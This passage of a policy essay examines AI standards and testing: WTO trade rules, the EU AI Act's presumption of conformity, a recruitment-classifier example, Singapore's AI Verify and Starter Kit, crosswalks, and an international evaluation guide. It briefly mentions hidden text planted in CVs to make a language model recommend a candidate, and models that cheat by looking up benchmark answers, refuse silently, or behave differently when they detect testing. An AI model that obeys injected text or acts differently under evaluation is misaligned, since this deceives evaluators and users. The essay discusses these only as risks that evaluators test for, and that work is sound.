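Governments also have a legal reason to prefer international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that regulates a product has to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for its rules. This also applies to standards whose completion is imminent. The agreement contains similar duties for conformity assessment procedures in Article 5.4 and for national standards in Annex 3 (Locks, 2023).

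Following an international standard also protects a government in a trade dispute. If its rule serves a legitimate objective such as health or safety and follows the standard, the WTO presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

Article 2.4 makes an exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. A country could reasonably invoke this exception if the international standard for an AI product had no test for a known danger.

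The WTO committee that oversees the agreement has adopted six principles for developing international standards, including transparency, openness to all WTO members, and consensus. The agreement itself does not list the organisations whose standards count as international. ISO and IEC documents usually satisfy these principles, but the Network's testing guides probably do not, because ten members wrote them and other countries could not take part on equal terms. A government that turned such a guide into a compulsory test therefore could not rely on the same protection.

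This is still hypothetical for most national evaluation bodies. The duty in Article 2.4 applies to mandatory product rules, but AISI and NIST's evaluation centre test models by voluntary agreement, so they break no trade rule by ignoring ISO/IEC standards. The EU and China have more reason to worry because they impose requirements on companies.

It is also unclear how well the agreement fits AI, because it covers goods, and companies sell much of their AI as an online service. A South Korean trade official's article on the legal problems the AI Act raises under the agreement, *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), observes that the agreement's drafters had static, tangible goods in mind. AI systems can have features of both goods and services, and they keep changing after sale. WTO members had done little to settle the matter by 2024, when *Navigating the AI Frontier in International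 Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) found that their discussions of AI mostly concerned electronic commerce.

The WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) agreement does not demand accreditation, although Kuch and Kirmes write that the WTO does. Members must accept foreign assessment results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as good as their own, and should treat accreditation as an indication of competence. More recent guidelines from the WTO's TBT committee also note the value of accreditation without making it compulsory, according to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*.

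### The AI Act's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act gives standards a specific legal effect. The European Commission starts the standard-setting process by requesting standards for specific provisions. For the AI Act, it requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, and JTC 21 took on the work.

Bisconti and Galisai describe how the committee turns the request into a standard. Its drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex maps the standard's requirements to the provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The national standards bodies then comment and vote. Finally, the Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

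Only this last step creates the presumption of conformity. In a reply to a complaint about the standards process, published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation. Bisconti and Galisai more cautiously write that the company still has to comply with the law, but the burden of proof shifts. An authority can still act against a dangerous product that follows the standard, but it must first overcome the presumption. The presumption also covers only the provisions that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, though this will usually be more work.

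EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The other standards are late, which is partly why the EU has postponed some of the Act's requirements. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

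Four of JTC 21's documents form the core of the set.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement. The quality management system must include a strategy for complying with the Act and written procedures for matters including design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents.

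The draft on risk management supports Article 9, which requires a provider to identify the risks that its system poses to people, reduce them, test the system, and repeat this process throughout the system's life. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose and that the provider itself has set in advance.

The trustworthiness framework comes closest to the characteristics that NIST and SC 42 list. One part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covers accuracy and robustness. An evaluator would look here for requirements on what the system itself does.

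The fourth document, on conformity assessment, covers how a provider or an outside assessor should check a system against the Act's requirements. JTC 21 has separate drafts on datasets, bias and cybersecurity, and is working on one about logging with ISO/IEC.

### Why Europe did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international management system standard for AI, already existed when JTC 21 was writing its own. CEN and CENELEC could have adopted it word for word, as they did with the ISO/IEC vocabulary, and the Commission could have cited it. A company could then have used one certificate in Europe and elsewhere, which is what supporters of international standards usually want.

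The most likely reason for a separate standard is that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act serve different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation reach objectives it sets for itself. The organisation decides which activities to include, what risks to accept and, within limits, which of the suggested controls to apply. The AI Act gives a provider much less choice. Its duties apply to every high-risk system the provider sells, and they protect the people the system affects, regardless of what risks the provider would accept. Smith, a standards specialist, equates "quality" with compliance in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the European draft.

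The way the presumption works supports the same conclusion. Anyone comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 item by item would find gaps where duties exist only in EU law, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities within the Act's deadlines. The presumption would not have covered these duties, so companies would have needed a second document anyway.

Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards import or refer to international clauses wherever possible and add their own only where EU law has no international counterpart. Trade law leaves room for such additions, since Annex 3 of the WTO agreement mentions an "insufficient level of protection" as a reason for a standards body to depart from an international standard. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should find much of EN 18286 familiar, but the certificate does not give the company the presumption of conformity.

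### A recruitment classifier

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject". The AI Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses, so the company has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The table lists the main requirements and shows what is missing. It relies largely on Kuch and Kirmes, who report that assessors still lack agreed metrics for bias and robustness, and on Bisconti and Galisai, who argue that general AI standards cannot set thresholds for every sector.

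| Requirement | Standard | Method of checking | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Audit of the company's procedures | The procedures meet each requirement |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risk management draft | Review of the company's records | **Missing:** the company judges which remaining risks are acceptable |
| Suitable data, examined for bias (Article 10) | Drafts on datasets and bias | **Missing:** several measures of bias, no agreed choice | **Missing** |
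| Logging (Article 12) | Trustworthiness framework, logging draft | Inspection of the logs | The logs contain the required information |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Trustworthiness framework | Inspection of the controls. **Missing:** a test of whether recruiters notice errors | **Missing** |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Trustworthiness framework | ISO/IEC methods for measuring classifiers | **Missing** |
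| Robustness (Article 15) | Trustworthiness framework | **Missing** for documents such as CVs | **Missing** |

An employer or a rejected applicant is most likely to ask about the bias requirement. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. The classifier selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones, regardless of sex. It selects 450 men (400 + 50) and 310 women (240 + 70).

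An assessor who asks whether qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview will find no bias, because the rate is 80 percent for both. An assessor who compares overall selection rates will find 31 percent for women and 45 percent for men, a ratio of about 0.69. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the AI Act contains no such figure. Two laboratories could therefore examine the same classifier, make no mistakes, and disagree about whether it is biased.

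ISO/IEC 24027, the document on bias that BSI uses in its audits, describes both of these measures and several others, but does not specify which one a recruitment tool should satisfy. The calculation also requires knowing who is qualified. In practice the company may have only its customers' past hiring decisions to go by, and these may be biased. JTC 21's draft on bias may narrow the options, but the committee writes for every kind of AI system, so it can hardly choose a ratio for hiring.

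Accuracy has a similar problem. A laboratory can measure the share of applications that the classifier sorts correctly and state the uncertainty of the result. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and nobody has said whether 85 percent is appropriate for hiring. A single percentage also doesn't show which kind of error the classifier makes.

It is not even clear what a robustness test should measure. Evaluators can measure how far an altered image is from the original, but they have no accepted way to do the same for a CV. A laboratory could change the layout, replace words with synonyms or add hidden text that instructs a language model to recommend the candidate, and each change would test something different.

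Once the company has collected all the evidence it can, it follows the "internal control" procedure that Article 43 of the Act sets for providers of recruitment systems. The company checks its own system against the requirements, signs a declaration that it conforms, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It doesn't need a notified body or receive a certificate. Of the sensitive uses that the Act lists alongside recruitment, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. The EU therefore relies on standards for hiring software but has not made accredited certification compulsory.

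A company that wants a certificate to show its customers could ask a certifier to audit its quality management against EN 18286. The certificate would cover the company's procedures but give no figure for bias. The company could instead have the classifier itself certified under ISO/IEC 17065. The certifier would then need a scheme for recruitment systems, and whoever wrote the scheme would have to fill most of the gaps in the table before anyone could use it.

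### Accrediting without settled methods

Critics object that accreditation presupposes agreed test methods, which AI testing still lacks. An accreditation body can confirm that a laboratory applies a method properly, but if experts do not agree on the method, accreditation makes one laboratory's choice look official.

The British government's September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance is good evidence for this objection, because the government wanted certification to work. It had a growing industry to support, of 524 companies worth about £1 billion in 2024. It considered three ways to improve the quality of these companies' work: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the companies. It decided to begin with the people.

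The government's reservations about the other two options, process certification and accreditation, resemble the arguments of certification's critics. Best practice is still developing, so certifying an assurance process could imply a consensus that does not exist. Certification is also static, which would make it harder for companies to change their methods as they learn. The standards that could support accreditation were "limited in number and scope", which the government expected to reduce accreditation's effect in the near term.

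The roadmap also warns that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, an estimate it takes from the World Privacy Forum, a research group. An accredited company could apply such a metric consistently for years. Cost is also a problem, especially for small firms. In a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an established international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, companies reported that certification took six months to a year on average, and many had not sought it because of the expense.

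The government rejected certification for the time being because it thought the market was not yet mature, but it identified accredited certification of management systems as perhaps the most feasible step in the near term. BSI was accredited to provide this two months later. Work to develop the assessors' profession has gone more slowly. A consortium for this purpose started in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), and will spend its first year on a code of ethics, a list of skills and the information that assessors need from their clients, rather than on test methods.

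Kuch and Kirmes have strong professional reasons to defend accreditation, but they largely agree with the critics about the facts. They call for scientifically proven measures of bias and robustness, reproducible procedures, and perhaps synthetic reference datasets that laboratories could use to check their tools. Until these exist, they propose that assessors examine complex models indirectly, by auditing the company's management system and monitoring the AI system in use.

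A laboratory can seek accreditation without a published standard, because ISO/IEC 17025 also allows it to use methods it has developed and validated itself. AISI or a private company could in principle obtain accreditation for its own test of a recruitment classifier. But a laboratory in another country might be accredited for a different test, and much of the benefit for trade would be lost because the two results would not be comparable.

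Bisconti and Galisai offer the fullest reply. They accept that the methods are immature and add their own reasons: models can produce different outputs from the same input, benchmarks often reward superficial patterns, and updates can make test results outdated. They still think committees should write standards now, because a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks and records that an auditor can check.

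They propose dividing the work between two kinds of standard. General standards would set out families of test methods, the evidence a provider must keep and how to report it. Sector standards would add the metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. For instance, a general standard on robustness might describe how to test a model on unfamiliar data, and a hospital standard would specify how many sick patients a triage system may miss. A railway standard could use the same tests with different limits.

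Formal standards would also change what counts as a repeatable result. When a laboratory repeats a test under controlled variations, its measurements would have to stay within declared limits, but the model's outputs would not have to be identical. The laboratory would report the variance and a confidence interval along with the score. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, a standard could require a gradual release, with monitoring to detect harm early.

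This is a convincing answer to the claim that it is too early to write any standards. Requirements for logs, documentation and test reports do not depend on a perfect measure of bias, and they would make it easier to compare methods later. The argument is less convincing as a case for certifying products now, because it leaves the pass marks to sector standards that mostly do not exist. A committee writing a recruitment standard would have to decide whether men and women should be selected at the same rate, or whether qualified men and women should have the same chance of selection. Better measurement would not settle that choice, and an accredited laboratory could not test whether a product met the standard until the committee had made it.

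## The case for national testing frameworks mapped to international ones

A government does not have to wait for committees to settle pass marks. It can write a testing scheme that companies can use now, show in a table how the scheme corresponds to international documents, and take what it learns to the standards committees later. Singapore has gone furthest with this approach. IMDA, in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), calls the guide a "first step towards codifying standards" for AI testing. (LLM stands for large language model.)

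One argument for national testing frameworks is that companies already run language models in banks, hospitals and airports and need some way of testing them this year. Using a national scheme also shows which tests are practical, something an international committee would otherwise have to guess. National frameworks can also draw on local knowledge. In a Singaporean pilot, one firm tested a customer service chatbot for answers that might offend religious, cultural and racial sensitivities in Malaysia. An international committee could describe how to run such a test but would struggle to write the questions.

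### AI Verify

IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched AI Verify as a trial version in May 2022 and released it as open source in June 2023. It consists of a checklist and testing software. A company can assess its own system or hire someone else to do it.

The checklist covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth, which includes social and environmental well-being. Each principle has several outcomes, and for each outcome the checklist sets out one or more processes for achieving it and the evidence a company should keep. The online version has 106 checks, ranging from one on explainability to 17 on safety, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

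One outcome under reproducibility is that a model gives consistent output for the same input. In the current edition, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), the company tests this by running the same input several times and checking whether the results stay within limits the system's owner accepts. The company then keeps a record, ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A", and can add an explanation. Because the owner sets the limits, two companies could both truthfully tick "Yes" for systems whose outputs vary by very different amounts.

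The software tests explainability, robustness and fairness. The explainability test estimates how much each input feature contributed to a result. The fairness test can compare groups' overall selection rates and the selection rates of their qualified members, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, a guide by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). These two measures gave conflicting results for the recruitment classifier. AI Verify would show the company the conflict but not resolve it, because its designers chose not to set pass marks. They hoped testers in each industry would converge on workable ones.

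The first version supported only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The May 2025 edition also covers generative AI and marks each process as relevant to traditional AI, generative AI or both. Its processes include labelling AI-generated content and detecting personal data in a model's output.

Other requirements became looser. In the older wording, which FPF's *Annex* (2024) reproduces, reviewers checked that a model produced the same output from the same input. "Consistent" output is now enough, since a chatbot rarely repeats an answer word for word. Tracing a result back to the underlying model and source code now applies only to traditional AI.

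### The Starter Kit

Under AI Verify a company has to run regular safety tests, but the checklist does not explain how. IMDA wrote the Starter Kit for this purpose and published version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on a draft. It covers applications built on language models, such as a bank's customer chatbot, and not the models themselves. It deals with five risks:

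- hallucination and inaccuracy;
- bias in decision-making, which the draft did not include;
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal material;
- leaks of sensitive data;
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override an application's safeguards.

The company decides which risks apply and sets its thresholds, then runs the tests and judges whether the results are good enough. IMDA recommends testing the whole application before its parts. Suppose a chatbot answers questions by searching an insurer's policy documents. The tester compares its answers with known correct ones. If many are wrong, the tester checks whether the search found the right passages, to learn whether the search or the model needs repair. To test for bias, the tester can compare results across groups, or change one attribute of an applicant and see whether the decision changes.

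IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some of these tests but none for bias or data leakage, because these two risks depend too much on what the application does and what data it can reach. It also rejects a universal pass mark and has each organisation set its own threshold, since a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than an application for general enquiries.

Companies can run some of the tests in Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source software, which gives a grade from A to E. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* lets users choose the number of prompts for a data leakage test. An A from 20 prompts is weaker evidence than an A from 2,000, so a buyer would need to see the number of prompts as well as the grade.

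IMDA describes the kit as aligned with the Measure function of NIST's framework and with the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on the AI system life cycle. The alignment is in subject matter, and IMDA had to supply the tests itself.

In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for testing AI agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reported that the launch followed cases of agents acting in unintended ways. Testers using the kit look at an agent's final answer and also at which tools it used, what data it accessed and what it decided.

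### What the pilot found

Much of the Starter Kit comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. They brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, the UK and the US. The applications included Changi Airport's chatbot, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, and an assistant for investigating money laundering.

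According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), participants found it hard to decide what to test and harder to find suitable test data. Thirteen of the 17 pairings reported difficulty with data. Testers used standard benchmarks in only five cases, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. These benchmarks cannot show whether a chatbot answers correctly from a company's internal documents, so testers usually had to create their own questions.

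They also had to decide what their metrics meant. "Faithfulness", a common measure of whether an answer sticks to its source, can mean that the source supports the answer or only that it doesn't contradict it. An answer that adds an invented but harmless detail would fail under the first meaning and pass under the second. General scores can also miss serious mistakes. A summary of a colonoscopy report might score well overall but give the wrong number of polyps, which could make it useless to a doctor.

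Most testers used a few hundred test cases. If an application fails once in every 100 answers, the chance that 300 independent test cases reveal no failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If it fails once in every 10,000 answers, that chance rises to 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97 percent. Tests of this size usually find common faults but miss rare ones, and a rare fault may matter a great deal in a hospital.

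Fourteen testers used a language model to judge the answers, because people could not have read enough of them. Most had human experts check a sample of the model's judgements. Participants asked for standards that would let two testers reach the same result on the same system, and for a scheme to accredit testing firms. Some who asked for accreditation were themselves testing firms, which stood to gain business from it.

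The pilot is good evidence of how professional testers work and the obstacles they face. It cannot show whether the applications were safe or whether the tests caught the important faults, because IMDA and the Foundation made it a rule not to ask for the results. That rule probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals.

### How to read a crosswalk

Singapore connects its scheme to international documents through crosswalks. In the crosswalk that NIST published in October 2023 (NIST, 2023), IMDA and NIST listed the AI Verify items relevant to each of the 19 categories in NIST's framework. The row for Govern 2, on accountability for AI risks, lists six items. A number such as 9.1 refers to an outcome and all its processes, while 9.3.1 refers to a single process.

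Some rows in the table are too broad to help much. Measure 2, on evaluating systems for trustworthiness, has matches under all eleven of AI Verify's principles, so a company looking for the right evidence would have to read most of the checklist. FPF explains that the table leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to compare them with. A company may still use the test results as evidence under Measure.

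The NIST (2025) crosswalk is much more precise. It matches each of the 212 suggested actions in NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the framework, with one to four AI Verify processes.

AI Verify Foundation's 2024 *Crosswalk* to ISO/IEC 42001 covers the nine groups of controls in the standard's Annex A but not the main clauses, which deal with matters such as leadership, internal audits and management reviews. Certifiers audit those clauses too, so a company could complete every AI Verify item in the mapping and still not qualify for a certificate.

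NIST has also mapped its framework to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. In the revised version, NIST writes "all sub-clauses" where it has included everything under a heading and "specific sub-clauses" where it has selected some. These labels show how much of a heading NIST included, not how closely the texts agree. Under Map, for example, NIST lists four sub-clauses on identifying risks, and it puts another, on identifying existing controls, under Measure. NIST uses "specific" there because it divided the heading between two functions, which together cover all of it.

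NIST lists one clause of ISO/IEC 23894, clause 6.2 on communication and consultation, as having no match. Someone else might have matched it with Govern 5, which deals with engaging the people involved in or affected by AI. Crosswalks depend on such judgements, and the tables rarely explain them.

| Crosswalk | Level of comparison | Gaps shown |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework to AI Verify (2023) | 19 categories | None |
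| ISO/IEC 42001 to AI Verify (2024) | Nine groups of controls | None |
| NIST generative AI profile to AI Verify (2025) | 212 suggested actions | None |
| NIST framework to ISO/IEC 23894 | Four functions | One ISO/IEC clause |
| NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42005 | 19 categories | Eight NIST categories |

Gaps in a mapping can be its most useful part. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which covers a standard for AI impact assessments, all four Manage categories are blank. A company can see from this that an impact assessment will not cover how it responds to the risks it finds. The three Singaporean tables have a match for every row, so either AI Verify is unusually complete or IMDA and its partners accepted rather loose matches.

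### Roles and responsibilities

Matches in the 2024 crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify can be loose. For example, the crosswalk matches ISO/IEC 42001 control group A.3, which has one control on roles and responsibilities for AI and another on reporting concerns, with AI Verify items 9.1, 9.3, 9.4 and 12.4.

The numbers appear to follow an older edition of AI Verify. In that edition, 9.1 called for clear roles and responsibilities, and 9.3 included access control (rules about who may train, review or deploy a model). 9.4 probably dealt with audit trails, judging by the order of the current edition. 12.4 may have concerned feedback about how AI affects people, since the 2023 crosswalk matches it with NIST's category on those effects.

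Suppose a bank has met the ISO/IEC controls with a chart of who is responsible for each AI system and a hotline for staff with concerns. The chart would satisfy most of 9.1, but the bank would need more evidence for 9.3 because the chart would not show that the bank's software prevents other people from deploying a model. A bank that had completed 9.1 and 9.3 might still have no hotline. Meeting either set of requirements would therefore be a good start on the other but would not satisfy it.

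The bank would also run into a more mundane problem, because the numbers have changed since 2024.

| Number in the 2024 crosswalk | Subject at the time | What the number means now | Where the subject is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Roles and responsibilities | AI policy | 9.5 |
| 9.3 | Access control | Suppliers | 9.6 |
| 9.4 | Probably audit trails | Decommissioning | 9.8 |
| 12.4 | Possibly feedback on effects | Nothing: section 12 no longer exists | Possibly 9.10 |

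Someone using the 2024 table with the 2025 checklist would collect documents about suppliers and decommissioning to prove that the bank had assigned responsibilities. The closest match to the ISO/IEC control on reporting concerns is now item 1.6, which covers reporting harmful effects and includes protection for whistleblowers, but the 2024 row does not list it.

### An inventory of AI systems

Govern 1.6 in NIST's framework calls for a way to keep an inventory of AI systems, with resources that reflect the organisation's risk priorities. NIST maps it to five parts of the guidance in Annex B of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. B.4.2 covers documenting resources in general, and B.4.3 to B.4.6 cover data, tools, computing systems and people.

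"Resources" means different things in the two documents. The NIST document uses it for the staff and money needed to keep the inventory, while the ISO/IEC document uses it for what goes into an AI system, such as its training data and the people who run it. A hospital could satisfy Govern 1.6 with a complete list of its 30 AI systems, including an owner and a risk rating for each, without recording any system's training data. Another hospital could follow the ISO/IEC guidance for every system its IT department knows about, documenting the data, tools and staff behind each one, and still have an incomplete inventory because one ward had started using a chatbot on its own.

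The match is still useful, because a hospital already documenting one system's resources can add that system to an inventory with little extra work. AI Verify's current item 9.12 covers both tasks by having the company record its AI systems, including those from third parties, and the data, tools, computing and staff each one needs. A company that did this thoroughly would come close to satisfying both documents.

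### Whether mapping is worth the effort

Two documents may cover the same topic and still require different things, as both rows show. Crosswalks also have no legal recognition. An AI Verify report does not entitle a company to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or create a presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act, and no foreign regulator has to accept it. A crosswalk is therefore much weaker than the mutual recognition arrangements between accreditation bodies.

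Supporters can reply that a crosswalk is meant to save companies from preparing the same documents twice. FPF cites the aim of reducing "industry's cost to meet multiple requirements", but neither FPF nor the crosswalks give figures. The savings would also be limited to paperwork. Many tests in the pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work per application, and a crosswalk that leaves out technical tests would not reduce that.

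The evidence that mapping exposes gaps is stronger. The 2023 crosswalk matched several NIST categories with a section of AI Verify called "Organisational Considerations", parts of which FPF's annex marks as still in development. IMDA had apparently found subjects in NIST's framework that its own checklist did not cover. The 2025 edition covers some of them in language close to NIST's. Item 9.11, on the resources needed to manage AI risks and on alternatives to using AI, repeats a NIST subcategory almost word for word. Item 9.12 follows Govern 1.6 and adds the four kinds of resources from ISO/IEC 42001. The mapping seems to have led to these changes in the national scheme.

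A common reference document also keeps the number of crosswalks manageable. Ten countries would need 45 crosswalks to map every scheme to every other, but only ten to map each scheme to one shared document. However, if an item in Singapore's scheme loosely matches one in NIST's framework, and that one loosely matches an item in Japan's guidelines, the Singaporean and Japanese items could have little in common.

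In 2024 Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST compared the terms in NIST's framework with those in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and then compared the content. Starting with the terms was sensible, because definitions of words such as "robustness" differ so much. Singapore's tables list item numbers without comparing definitions, but they map a checklist that specifies what evidence to keep, whereas Japan mapped general guidance for businesses. Japan's approach should help more with understanding what NIST means, and Singapore's with assembling a file for an auditor.

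### From a national scheme to an international proposal

In April 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting of SC 42, the international AI standards committee, and proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend. According to SmartCitiesWorld, the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, Singapore's ongoing programme for testing real applications.

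Singapore took almost four years to get from the first version of AI Verify to this proposal. In that time it learned lessons a committee would need, such as that off-the-shelf benchmarks suit few real applications and that testers use the same name for different metrics. It also gained some goodwill. Wael Diab, the chair of SC 42, praised the mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 as a practical contribution to global harmonisation, though he has an interest in seeing more countries use his committee's standards. Other countries can still change the proposal, and Singapore may have to revise its scheme to match.

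Singapore is pursuing formal standards alongside its national framework. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, leads a programme to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and accredit certifiers for it. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in October 2026. Pilot participants had requested such a scheme. If it relies on the Starter Kit, each client would still choose its own thresholds, so two applications could pass tests by the same accredited firm and have very different failure rates.

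## The case for settling evaluation methods before writing standards

Certification schemes and national frameworks both have too few test methods that experts agree on. Supporters of a third approach think evaluators should first try out methods, compare what they learn and publish shared guidance, and that committees should write formal standards once the methods have settled.

Several national evaluation bodies work this way. In September 2026 the British prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed on 12 October. In it, the institute said it would work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and that it did not want to impose requirements on developers. The statement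 covers how companies build and control advanced models as well as testing. According to AISI, progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and some risks now appear while a model is still in development.

NIST made a similar point about testing in January 2026, when it released AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark tests. It wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the draft's practices were established and which were still emerging. A standards committee would need to know this before deciding what to require.

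One practical reason to settle methods first is that evaluators tend to find the faults in a test by running it. The institute that wrote a guide can correct it fairly quickly, but to correct a standard, a committee has to reopen a text that many countries have agreed on.

### How the Network came to write a guide

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. That month, the Network took its present name and narrowed its purpose to improving the science of measuring what AI systems can do.

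Members give different reasons for this work. AISI emphasises trust and the adoption of AI across borders. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US centre founded the Network and that the centre's aims there include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Members with such different reasons can agree more easily on technical questions, such as how to report uncertainty, than on which risks matter most.

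In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. AISI summarised the questions as follows:

- whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm;
- what to prioritise when money, people and time are short;
- what information to share;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test whole systems as well as the models inside them.

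By July three members had each published an answer to a different question. Canada wrote about sharing information, Singapore about testing systems, and France's institute about priorities. According to AISI, the French institute advises evaluators to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

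The Network completed its guide to automated evaluation at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, seven months after the San Diego meeting. That is quick for a group of ten members. Choosing a narrow subject and building on NIST's draft helped. The guide covers the use of existing tests, often with another language model scoring the answers. The Network expects new evaluators to start with this kind of test.

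### The guide step by step

Suppose a health ministry hires an outside evaluator to help it choose between two language models for answering its scientists' chemistry questions.

The evaluator first writes down the objective, because later choices depend on it. Comparing two models for office use requires different questions from assessing whether a model could help someone make a poison.

The evaluator next defines the construct, which is the ability the test should measure. "Good at chemistry" is too vague. "Answers graduate-level chemistry questions correctly" is better, provided the evaluator also states what it leaves out, such as planning laboratory work. The Network advises evaluators to separate the skills involved. If many questions require long calculations, a model could score badly because of weak arithmetic, and the ministry would wrongly conclude that it is weak at chemistry.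 The evaluator must also explain why the chosen tasks are relevant to the ministry's work, which is the core of construct validity.

The evaluator then surveys public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions. For each one, the evaluator records what its makers say it measures, checks this against how they built it, and reads some of the questions. A benchmark on which both models score 98 percent is "saturated" and cannot show which is better. Questions that have been online for years may be in the models' training data. Scores also need a baseline, since 10 percent could be impressive on a test where experts score 12 percent.

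Automatic scoring makes it tempting to choose questions that a computer can mark easily, even if they are further from what the ministry wants to know. The Network therefore wants evaluators to justify using it and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

After choosing the benchmark, the evaluator designs a protocol for asking the questions, running the models and scoring the answers. The protocol must score both models the same way, but it can use different prompts for each. If the ministry plans to use one standard prompt for everything, the evaluator should test both models with it. If the ministry wants to know the best each model can do, a prompt that happens to suit only one of them would make the comparison unfair. The protocol should also resemble real use. Scientists at the ministry would probably type short, untidy questions, so a multiple-choice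 test could be misleading.

Elicitation, the adjusting of prompts and settings, comes next. The Network lists several settings that evaluators should record, including how much reasoning the model does before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company is running it. The company matters because two providers can serve the same model with different limits on input length, or in a compressed form that performs worse. A model's answers can still vary when its "temperature", which controls randomness, is set to zero, for example because of how the provider processes requests in batches.

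The evaluator starts with a small run to catch errors before paying for a large one. During the full run, the evaluator keeps complete logs of questions and answers, and the judge's logs if another model does the scoring. The evaluator also records the versions of the model and the test code, because the logs are of little use later without them.

Debugging continues throughout the evaluation. The Network wants evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results, because an average score can hide serious faults. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, refused to answer without saying so, or looked up the benchmark's answers online. It may also have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently, which the Network warns can happen without any mention in the model's output. If the results differ greatly from the developer's published results, the evaluator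 should check whether the provider is running a degraded version of the model.

Finally, the evaluator reports the scores with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

Two competent evaluators could follow all these steps and still choose different benchmarks, prompts and budgets for the same ministry. The guide therefore resembles a code of good laboratory practice and is not a test method in the strict sense. The Network also does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, even though it expects many of its readers to have small budgets.

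### Why the final questions must be new

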